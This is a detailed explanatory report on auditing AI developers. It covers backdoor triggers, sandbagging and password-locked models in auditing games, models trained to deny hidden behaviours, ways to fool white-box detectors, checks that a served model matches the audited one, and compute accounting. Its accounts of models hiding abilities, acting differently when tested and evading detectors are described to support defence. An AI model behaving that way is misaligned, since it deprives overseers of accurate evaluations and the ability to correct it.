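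The theorem doesn't protect a developer that plants a trigger by ordinary training on examples of the behaviour it wants. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the developer's training procedure can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender can run the same procedure and learn to recognise it too. The defender needs white-box access and at most as many labelled examples as the developer used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective trigger could be reconstructed, which is consistent with the theory.

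An auditor usually has no examples of triggered inputs, so this result is more useful for investigating an incident than for finding a trigger beforehand. It doesn't cover a developer that sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one randomly chosen input. The defender has an efficient strategy if the function belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient strategy exists for the much broader class of all reasonably sized circuits.

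A search that finds no trigger does not prove that the model has none, so the audit report should describe how the auditor searched and what kinds of trigger the search could have found.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

One way to disable an unknown trigger is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. If the trigger depends on a tiny change to the input, the noise masks that change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works when the noise is much larger than the change. However, a developer that knows how much noise to expect can plant a trigger that needs a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

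Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid sending the suspicious input to the model at all. They calculate the answer from the model's answers to random inputs, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15 per cent of its sums wrong. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three results:

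- 17 + 60 = 77
- 25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 is the same as 65)
- 77 + 65 = 42

The program never receives the sum 17 + 25, so an error planted there has no effect. The three results are all right at once about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, a mistake becomes very unlikely.

This method needs only black-box access, so the weights can stay secret. It assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the user can test. But the true answers must follow a fairly simple rule, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such rule gives the right reply to every request a chatbot might receive. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real-world models.

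### Planted behaviour, test recognition and underperformance

A model may also behave differently in an audit even if its developer did not plan it. In the Transluce experiment described earlier, models gave more cautious answers when the person asking worked at an AI lab. More seriously, a model may sandbag, which means hiding what it can do. For instance, a model that sandbags on a test of hacking skills could look safe enough to release with few safeguards.

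*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a model could come to underperform on tests. A dishonest developer could train the model to fail them. A careless developer could try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. A capable model could also recognise a test and deliberately underperform to achieve some other goal. The paper notes that frontier models already have many of the abilities this would require, including behaving differently under evaluation and imitating weaker systems.

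An auditor may be unable to tell these cases apart, because in each the model does worse on the test than it could. The weights don't record the reason for their values. If the model reasons in text about whether to fail, that text could reveal a strategy. But a developer can train the behaviour in directly, so that no such reasoning appears. A developer caught with a planted trigger can also call it an accident. Training data, internal messages and interviews with staff are better evidence of intent. Without them, the auditor should report the behaviour and the conditions under which it appears, without claiming to know the cause.

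### The case for deeper access

Auditors disagree about how much the model's internals help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can understand a model from its outputs alone, because there are too many possible inputs to test. The white-box techniques described earlier, such as retraining a copy of the model or calculating how to change an input, let an auditor search for failures instead of guessing where they are. The paper also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the developer's own test results, which can suggest where to look.

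*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, and the auditor can apply the same test to any type of model. A list of suspicious internal features doesn't by itself show that the model ever does anything wrong. An auditor can use both, first examining the internals to find a suspicious input and then running the model on that input to confirm the behaviour.

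### AuditBench

Researchers have begun to measure how well this works by planting behaviours in models and asking others to find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model, in one of two ways, to deny its behaviour.

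An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The agent counted as successful if any guess was right. It always had ordinary chat access and usually one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's part | Black-box | 53.2% |
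| A second AI model writes many openings for the target's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's internal signals to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with the easier models. Five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in denial. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, splits a network's internal signals into features that people can label. In a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it picked up features related to regulation, and the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 attempts to 8. But the agent found the same behaviour 15 times in 16 using black-box tools with a second AI model. On models with the stronger training in denial, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest models, no tool improved its success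 rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The behaviour that depended on the user's employer most resembles a hidden trigger. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. The agent found it only after using a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker training to deny the behaviour.

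AuditBench didn't test fine-tuning or searches that calculate how to change an input, so these results don't refute Casper and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent also caused some failures, because it often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. They expect more capable agents to do better. In an earlier exercise that they cite, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

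Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 policy texts and gave it internal evidence from a different case each time. Of the 60 reports, 39 reached largely correct conclusions but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those included a warning that the evidence was weak. The task was to interpret policies, not to find hidden behaviour, but an auditor could test its own AI tools the same way by mixing in evidence from another model.

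### Drawing out hidden abilities by fine-tuning

AuditBench can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included harmless models in the exercise that Taylor and colleagues report. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to find the two underperformers.

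In the first phase, the blue team could read the models' answers, try different instructions and examine their internal signals, but not train them. After up to 160 hours of work, it classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the underperformers. The red team had trained Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, to imitate one with 8 billion, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model.

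The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a network's internal signals. They correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had planted, such as frequent double negatives.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task it tried, it trained the model on a single correct solution and measured how much the score improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming went from 25 to 96 per cent. Oak was also underperforming, but only on hacking tasks. The team ran out of time to train it on one, and training it on other tasks didn't help. The team classified two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

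After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking solution, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password alone raised it by 13 points, so the gain from training was larger than what Oak had been hiding. One harmless model also gained ten points on science questions from the same kind of training. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

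An auditor that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the model's score after fine-tuning as an estimate of its ability, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the evaluation task for this purpose, but warn that the method's reliability needs more research. Fine-tuning requires correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model could also perform well on the training tasks and continue to underperform on others.

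A developer might try to block the method by making its model resist training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any neural network can be rewritten to give the same answers but not change under standard training. An auditor would probably notice that training had no effect, and should then treat the test as failed.

### How a skilled developer's trigger would differ

Neither exercise tested a trigger like the one in the lending example. The red team's two underperforming models did badly by default on the tasks where their ability was hidden, and did better when given the password. Ordinary tests of those tasks therefore revealed the low scores, although these could be mistaken for a weaker model's. The blue team also knew what good performance looked like, so it could provide correct solutions. A model with a planted trigger behaves well until someone uses the trigger, and the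 auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. The auditor would therefore learn little from fine-tuning the model on correct answers.

AuditBench is closer to this situation, but its hidden behaviours appeared in response to ordinary topics or types of user, not to a secret string. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make a model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed more gradually. The agent knew that there was something to find, and it was allowed a generous ten guesses.

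A dishonest developer could also train its model against white-box detectors, which the red team wasn't allowed to do. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can fool the detectors. But they also point out that their directly trained models may be harder to detect than models that learn to underperform by accident. The success rates in both exercises are too uncertain to use as detection rates for a real audit, and they are probably too optimistic for a carefully planted trigger.

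### Searching while the weights stay hidden

Most of these tools don't require the auditor to see the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters.

| Tool | What the auditor needs | Role of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Ordinary questions and answers | Stay hidden |
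| Making the model continue raw text or a half-written answer | Control over the exact text the model receives | Stay hidden |
| Searches guided by word probabilities | The probabilities | Stay hidden |
| Searches that calculate how to change an input | Gradients, which measure how small changes affect the output | Software reads them; the auditor needn't |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | The network's internal signals | Software reads them; the auditor needn't |
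| Fine-tuning | Permission to train a copy and test it | Software changes the copy; the auditor needn't see it |

An enclave can run the tools in the last three rows, at the reduced speeds described earlier. If the developer offers them through its own software instead, the auditor has to trust that software. The developer could claim to have fine-tuned the model but return answers from the original, which would make a hidden ability seem absent. The auditor can guard against this by adding a few invented facts to its training examples and checking whether the retrained copy knows them. If it does, some training took place, but the developer may still have left out some of the examples or trained the wrong model.

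## Tying the result to the deployed model and finding undeclared ones

An auditor that has tested a committed model and searched it for hidden behaviour has learned about only one file of weights. The developer may still serve its customers a different model, perhaps because a smaller one is cheaper to run, and it may have other models it never declared. The answers customers receive can reveal a swap, but an undeclared model may never serve customers. To find one, the auditor has to look for the chips that ran it and the people who worked on it.

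### Certificates and proofs for live answers

The most direct evidence is a signed certificate that arrives with each answer. The developer runs its public service in an enclave, which signs the hash of the weights, the hash of the surrounding software and settings, the customer's request, and the answer. The customer's software compares the two hashes with those in the audit report and rejects the answer if they differ. Nobody can edit the answer afterwards without invalidating the signature, so any filter that changes answers has to run inside the enclave.

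Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that running a model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave reduced its tokens per second by 15 per cent when the service handled one request at a time, but by only 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once, as a busy service would. They consider enclaves the most robust protection against swapped models, provided that developers adopt them and customers can find out which hashes to expect. Customers also have to check that answers are certified, because a developer could send uncertified ones to anyone whose software accepts them.

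A zero-knowledge proof could replace the signature, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. FlashProve takes 72 times the ordinary chip time, so no busy service would attach a proof to every answer. The developer could instead commit to each day's answers and prove a random few hundred that the auditor picks afterwards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme that would reduce the computation further by revealing only the values along one path through the network. In its experiments, several attempts to forge a record that would pass the check all failed, but this is weaker evidence than a proof of soundness because someone may find a better forgery.

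### Testing the text alone

If the developer offers neither certificates nor proofs, the auditor can pose as a customer and examine the text it gets back, but the obvious tests work badly. Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, and most named their family correctly, but fewer than 5 per cent of answers about size or compression were right. A standing instruction to claim another identity usually defeated this test. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model's style. Earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but the classifiers did no better than guessing when the only difference was that the developer had compressed the weights to 8 bits. Compression also barely changed exam scores, with one 70-billion-parameter model scoring 78.2 per cent before it and 77.8 per cent after.

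A developer can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test for this case in *API-TAIL* (2026). The test was difficult to design because honest services also differ from one another. Each chooses its own temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, and some discourage repetition or add standing instructions. These choices shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

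The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates the surprisal of each word in an answer, which is −log of the probability the copy gives to that word. It then computes a score for the whole answer:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the claimed model's own answers would have an average surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprisal of 58 scores 3.6. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centered around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold beforehand by generating honest answers under 16 to 19 permitted combinations of settings.

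In one of the four test conditions, the auditor flagged a service if more than five of 200 answers scored above 3. Suppose 1 per cent of honest answers score above 3, and 30 per cent of the substitute model's answers do. An honest service would produce about two such answers, and the auditor would wrongly flag it 1.6 per cent of the time. If the developer swaps the model for a tenth of the requests, the expected count is 200 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 7.8, and the auditor catches the swap about 80 per cent of the time. If the developer swaps it for only a twentieth, the chance falls to 37 per cent.

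Mei and colleagues simulated such swaps by mixing real answers from other models with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed a service that claimed to run the open model Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for a tenth of the requests.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 100% | 100% |
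| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics card. But the result in the last row is serious for an auditor, because a developer might have an older release at hand that never passed the audit. Doubling the number of requests didn't improve that result.

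On 26 real services that Mei and colleagues considered honest, the test wrongly flagged at most 6.9 per cent of audits on any one service. An auditor running it weekly on the service with the highest rate would expect three or four false alarms a year. Confirming each alarm with a second batch of fresh requests would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5 per cent.

Text tests detect some changes well and others poorly. One service openly adds its own standing instructions, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Services with weights compressed to 4 bits passed when the answers were short. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared its own test with two others, and none of them reliably detected 8-bit compression on two of the three models it examined. The paper's own test did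 best at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules.

A service that passes has behaved like the audited model on the auditor's prompts. A developer that fine-tuned the model to respond to a secret trigger would also pass, because the model's answers to ordinary prompts would hardly change.

### Watching for changes

An auditor that doesn't have the claimed model can compare a service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of why this matters. In 2025, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the chatbot Grok's standing instructions three times. That same year, faults in Anthropic's serving software went unnoticed for weeks, although at their worst they affected 16 per cent of requests to one of its models.

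Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely next word. Suppose the two words have equal scores and the temperature is 0.01. Raising one score by 0.01 multiplies that word's odds by e^(0.01/0.01), or 2.7, so the model picks it 73 per cent of the time instead of 50. If one word already led by a full point, the same change would have no visible effect. To find prompts with near-ties, the auditor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. On most services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor later repeats the prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has shifted. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services and put its cost at a thirtieth of that of earlier text-only methods.

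If the service also reports the probabilities of its words, the auditor can detect even smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected one step of fine-tuning by averaging these probabilities over repeated requests for a single token. However, many services don't report these probabilities, and a developer under audit could stop reporting them.

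While testing the committed model, an auditor could record prompts for which the model's likeliest answers are nearly tied, then send them to the public service and compare the answers. Because such sensitive tests also react to harmless changes, the auditor would first have to learn how much the answers shift when the same model runs on different chips. It should also keep finding new prompts, because a developer that recognises the old ones could send them to the audited model and everything else to another.

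### Recomputing answers on a trusted copy

A stronger check is to rerun real customer requests on the audited model. The auditor needs the weights for this, or a trusted machine that holds them, such as an enclave whose attestation matches the developer's commitment. Simply comparing the new text with the original reply doesn't work, because models choose words partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. Even with the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues found no exact match between commercial services and their own copies of the models in 100 requests.

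*DiFR* removes most of this uncertainty by having the service and the auditor use the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match. Where they differ, the auditor measures how far the service's token fell short of the one the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen, and averages these gaps over many tokens. The developer has very little room to cheat, because the seed leaves only two or three plausible alternatives for the few tokens that differ.

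A second version compares the network's internal signals, which the service compresses into a short fingerprint and sends with the answer. The two checks complement each other because this one needs far fewer tokens but doesn't show that the model chose the words. A developer could write any text, run the audited model over it, and send a valid fingerprint.

| Method | What the auditor uses | Small change it detected | Output needed |
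|---|---|---|---|
| Text test by Mei and colleagues | Text and a copy of the model | A tenth of the answers swapped, in most cases | 200 answers |
| Recomputed tokens in *DiFR* | Text, seeds and a copy of the model | Weights compressed to 4 bits | 300 tokens |
| Recomputed tokens in *DiFR* | Text, seeds and a copy of the model | Stored results for earlier words compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens |
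| Recomputed fingerprints in *DiFR* | Fingerprints and a copy of the model | Weights compressed to 4 bits | 2–4 tokens |

The figures from *DiFR* are for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and for cases in which every answer has the fault. A developer that compressed the model for only a few customers would therefore be harder to catch. Results also depend on how much variation the auditor tolerates. When the honest answers came from several kinds of chip, the basic token check could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the three models.

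Many services don't let outsiders set the seed. The auditor can then ask for answers at temperature zero, which removes the random choice, but a dishonest developer could use the right model only for those requests. An auditor with legal powers should insist on seeds for ordinary traffic.

### AFTUNE in use

AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues that rechecks fine-tuning in small blocks, also covers the answers a model gives afterwards. The service records each request in the same way, and the customer can later have any group of layers rechecked. Checking one group is enough to detect that the developer used another model, because every group will be wrong, but if the developer altered only the last few layers, the auditor will detect it only by happening to pick those.

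On two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording made answers 4 to 15 per cent slower and used 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request. Checking a request took 6 to 27 seconds. A service with a million requests a day would have to store about one to four terabytes a day until the auditor had made its choice.

Rounding is a problem here too, because in the 16-bit format common in AI, the legitimate differences between two machines were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore require 32-bit numbers for this check, which take up twice the memory. They add that an attacker would rarely have time to compute such changes while a customer waits, but they don't count this as a guarantee.

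For fine-tuning, they calculated how often random checks would expose different kinds of cheating in a small run on the 8-billion-parameter model. If the developer skipped half the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would reveal it 99 per cent of the time. If it poisoned a tenth of the data, checking 20 per cent of all blocks would reveal it only 36 per cent of the time, but checking 10 per cent of the blocks where data enter the model would raise that to 98 per cent. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, the auditor would have to check half of all blocks to have an even chance of detecting it. Recording slowed the fine-tuning of the two language models by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on the size of the blocks.

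### When the weights match and the system has changed

All these checks can succeed while customers get a system that would fail the audit. Suppose a lending model scores every applicant, and separate software approves those above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 600, the software approves 60 per cent of one group and 57 per cent of another. With a cut-off of 650, it approves 45 and 35 per cent. Raising the cut-off widens the gap from three percentage points to ten without changing the model's weights.

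The developer should therefore commit to everything that shapes an answer, including its standing instructions, filters, routing rules and list of tools. Some of these have to change for ordinary business reasons, so the two sides need to agree in advance which changes the audit result can survive. For a chatbot that passed a test of dangerous capabilities, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the system | May vary | Voids the result |
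|---|---|---|
| Weights | The machines that hold them | Further training, or compression that the audit didn't cover |
| Standing instructions | Marked fields, such as the date | New text on a subject the audit tested |
| Filters | Additions to a list of blocked requests | Removing a filter or making it more lenient |
| Routing | The share of traffic each audited model gets | Sending requests to an unaudited model |
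| Tools | The web pages a search tool finds | A new power to act, such as running code |
| Temperature | Any value within the tested range | Any value outside it |

Developers often test a model's original weights but serve a compressed version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that a signature on the original doesn't by itself verify the compressed file. Even without tampering, compressing the same model with different software builds can produce different files. In one case, the paper's experiments produced three different files this way, and the published file matched none of them. An auditor who has to tolerate such differences can't detect tampering below a certain level, which the paper puts at 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the weights in one 4-bit format. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 1.6 to 16 million weights. The auditor can avoid this problem by testing the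 compressed version that customers will use.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would combine automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of the public service, with reviews after each major release or serious incident and periodic deep examinations of things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A developer that must make an urgent repair could get a few days to pass the affected tests again.

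### The best-behaved model in the company

A developer can follow all of these rules for the model it submitted and still keep worse models elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a company's risk by examining one part of it in isolation. They stress that a model can cause harm without being released to the public, for instance when the company uses it internally.

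Suppose a public model handles 90 per cent of a company's requests and answers 1 per cent of them harmfully. An internal model that the auditor never saw handles the other 10 per cent and answers 12 per cent of them harmfully. The company's overall rate of harmful answers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 per cent, and more than half of those answers come from the internal model. If that model can also change the company's code or security settings, one of its mistakes may do more damage than many mistakes by the public model.

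The auditor can ask the developer for a register of all its models that lists a commitment to each model's weights, who uses it, what it may do and which model it came from. The developer has to complete the register before it learns which entries the auditor will test. This prevents the developer from choosing its best-behaved model for the test, but it could still leave a model out of the register.

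### Accounting for computing power

Training a large model takes so many chips for so long that it is hard to hide in the accounts. The auditor can compare the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company says they did. Take a developer with 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and suppose its records show the following:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
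| Declared training runs | 500 |
| Answering customers | 250 |
| Repairs and idle time | 80 |
| Unexplained | 46 |

If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, the unexplained hours would be enough for about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two thirds of the 10^26 at which the audit requirement in the engrossed Illinois text applies. The unexplained hours are only 5 per cent of the total, and sloppy record-keeping could easily produce a gap of that size.

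The developer could also hide a run by reporting it as other work. If it overstated the time spent on customers by 50 million hours, the hidden capacity would rise to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The auditor can check the reported customer time against bills, since a company that charges by the token knows how many it sold. Internal use generates no bills, so the auditor needs logs for it and should rerun a random sample of the logged work to confirm it took place. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should receive records of how a company allocates its computing power.

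Measurements from outside the chips make the logs harder to falsify. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts when working and 0.4 when idle, and the developer claims that the unexplained 46 million hours were idle time. If the chips were actually working, the site would have used 46 gigawatt-hours more than the records imply, about 4 per cent of its yearly total. An accurate meter would show the extra use, but not what the chips were doing. Network traffic gives more evidence of their activity, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating its own attempts at tasks, which can look much like answering customers.

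All of this covers only the chips the auditor knows about. A developer could rent others under a different company's name. Invoices from chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers may reveal those chips, and the auditor should get the invoices from the companies that issued them rather than from the developer.

Even perfect accounts of large training runs would miss many undeclared models. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. In the example, that is about 4,200 chip-hours, or 0.0005 per cent of the year's capacity. Accounting for computing power can therefore show that a company probably has no secret frontier model trained from scratch, but not that it has no secret variant of a declared one, such as a version with its safety training removed.

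### Evidence from places and people

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. At those sites, they can count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the declared list. A surprise visit gives the developer less time to move machines or stop a job. Inspectors can also pick a machine, ask the engineer on duty what it is running, and look for that job in the log they have already received.

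Interviews with employees can reveal things that no machine records. Interviewers learn most when they ask specific questions, such as which models someone used last week and who approved access to them, and when the employees had no chance to agree on their answers. If an engineer mentions a model that isn't in the register, the auditor can search the logs for that name. Staff often use nicknames for declared models, so the name may refer to one that is already in the register.

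A whistleblower may come forward without being asked. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of exposure that year is then 64 per cent if 50 people know, and less than 10 per cent if five do. These chances are probably not independent, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fear of losing their jobs. Legal protection, rewards and a way to contact the auditor without going through the company would make people more likely to come forward.

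A secret training run at the frontier needs many engineers and millions of chip-hours, so both the accounts and the staff are likely to reveal it. But a handful of people can fine-tune a declared model over a weekend. For such variants, the auditor has to rely mostly on controlling copies of the weights. This requires logs of every time someone loads or retrains a copy, and staff who would notice if the logs were switched off.

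## Protecting the developer's secrets and the auditor's tests

Logs, internal messages and candid interviews would help an auditor find an undeclared model, but developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to them. Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor have to agree on what each may keep from the other, and every restriction can leave the auditor with less evidence.

### When a secret is also evidence

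The developer has to protect its weights and training data, and according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, even the size of the weights or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive. The auditor has to hide its questions, scoring rules and suspicions, because a developer that knows where the auditor will look can fix or hide problems there beforehand.

Some of the developer's secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, a developer's reinforcement learning method is a trade secret, but it may be the reason a model learned to cheat. An auditor that can't see the method may notice the cheating without realising that the next model will learn it too. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that a person familiar with the talks between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters this overlap between secrets and evidence leads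 to disputes and redactions.

Limits on which results the auditor may take away can hide faults in the same way. Suppose an auditor asks 10,000 questions, 100 on each of 100 dangerous subjects, and the developer lets the auditor take away only the total number of harmful answers. If the total is 50, the auditor sees a rate of only 0.5 per cent. But 40 of the 50 could be about nerve agents, which would mean the model gave harmful answers to 40 per cent of the questions on that subject. A separate total for each subject would expose the fault and reveal very little more about the model.

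### What the results reveal

A large or detailed result can reveal the weights even when the inputs stay hidden during the calculation. The table shows how much data an audit of 10,000 prompts could release. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for one token.

| What leaves the machine | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of failures | 14 bits | 2 bytes |
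| Totals for 100 subjects | 100 × 7 bits | 88 bytes |
| Pass or fail for each prompt | 10,000 × 1 bit | 1.25 kilobytes |
| One activation vector of 8,192 numbers per prompt | 10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 164 megabytes |
| All the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model | 744 billion × 1 byte | 744 gigabytes |

These sizes limit how much an auditor can steal directly. If a dishonest auditor's scoring program copied weights into the pass-or-fail results, it could take 1,250 weights per audit and would need about 595 million audits to take them all. If it copied them into activation vectors instead, it would need about 4,500 audits. But if the auditor recorded a vector for every token of 1,024-token prompts at five layers, the output would be 839 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model.

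But a small output can still leak valuable information. A thief who copied the encrypted weights on their way to an enclave could decrypt all of them with a 32-byte key, so the audit program must have no way to read that key. A single bit can reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

Activation vectors also reveal the width of a layer, which equals their length, and can reveal its weights. Many steps in a network multiply a vector by a table of weights, and anyone who sees enough different vectors before and after such a step can calculate the table. For a step with 8,192 inputs, 10,000 prompts could be enough. A developer should therefore avoid releasing the vectors on both sides of the same step.

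### Four limits and their cost in accuracy

**Output limits** fix the form and size of the results in advance. The auditor loses little by seeing only the totals for each subject, as the nerve-agent example shows. For white-box tests, the enclave can analyse the vectors and release one two-byte score per prompt, or 20 kilobytes in total instead of 164 megabytes. But the auditor then has to know beforehand what to look for. A score for signs of deception won't show that the model treats one nationality differently, and testing a new idea requires another run.

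**Review of the audit code** lets the developer check that the program can release only what the two sides agreed. Reading the whole program would expose the auditor's methods, but if a strict output limit lets only 1.25 kilobytes leave, the developer may be willing to leave the scoring rules unread. Review leaves a fixed test just as accurate, but it slows down a search in which each finding suggests the next experiment. If every change takes a day to review, 40 successive experiments require eight working weeks of review. A list of approved operations, like the one in Pour Demain's proposed design, avoids most of this delay.

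**Query budgets** limit how many questions the auditor can ask, because answers that are harmless alone can together reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor may ask only whether a model's failures on 10,000 prompts exceed a number the auditor chooses each time. By halving the range of possible totals with each question, it can find the exact number of failures in 14 questions. Or suppose it asks how many of 10,000 training records mention a certain drug, then asks the same about all the records except Maria's. If the answers are 412 and 411, Maria's record mentions the drug.

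A tight limit on prompts makes the audit less accurate. Cutting the test from 10,000 prompts to 1,000 widens the 95 per cent margin of error from 1.4 percentage points to 4.3. The chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 prompts falls from almost 100 per cent to 63 per cent.

**Noise** makes comparisons like the one about Maria unreliable. Under differential privacy, the enclave can protect a count by adding a random number x, drawn with a probability proportional to

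e^(−b|x|)

where b is the privacy budget. In 95 per cent of cases, x lies within 3/b of zero. If b is 0.1, the count will usually be off by no more than 30. That is 0.3 percentage points for a question about 10,000 records, but 15 points for a question about 200.

The budgets of separate questions add up. After 20 questions at 0.1 each, the total budget is 2, and one person's record can change the probability of the combined answers by a factor of e², or about 7.4. To keep the total at 0.1, each question gets only 0.005. The usual error then grows to 600 records, which is six percentage points in a set of 10,000 records.

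This guarantee protects individual records, but not weights. Noise in activation vectors makes the weights harder to calculate, but an auditor can reduce the noise to a tenth by repeating a prompt 100 times and averaging the results. The enclave should therefore return the same noisy results whenever the auditor repeats a prompt. The noise has to come from the enclave or from joint coin tossing, because a developer that chose the noise could turn a fail into a pass.

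### Keeping tests secret on the developer's machines

An enclave can hide the auditor's questions from the developer if nobody has tampered with the hardware, and the hidden audit sets described earlier conceal which questions count. Without such protection, the auditor has to withhold its questions until the developer has committed to the model, and use them only once.

To check for leaks, the auditor can write 2,000 questions, pick 1,000 at random for the first audit and hold back the rest. Suppose a later model gets 92 per cent of the used questions right but only 80 per cent of the unused ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so a 12-point gap is strong evidence that the developer trained on the first set. The auditor then has to write new questions, because this check uses up the second set.

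Auditors have less privacy when they work inside the developer's company. The developer can usually monitor the laptops it issues, so auditors who use them should write secret tests on their own machines elsewhere. The developer can also infer what auditors suspect from the files they open, so an auditor interested in one incident could request the records of ten to hide which one matters.

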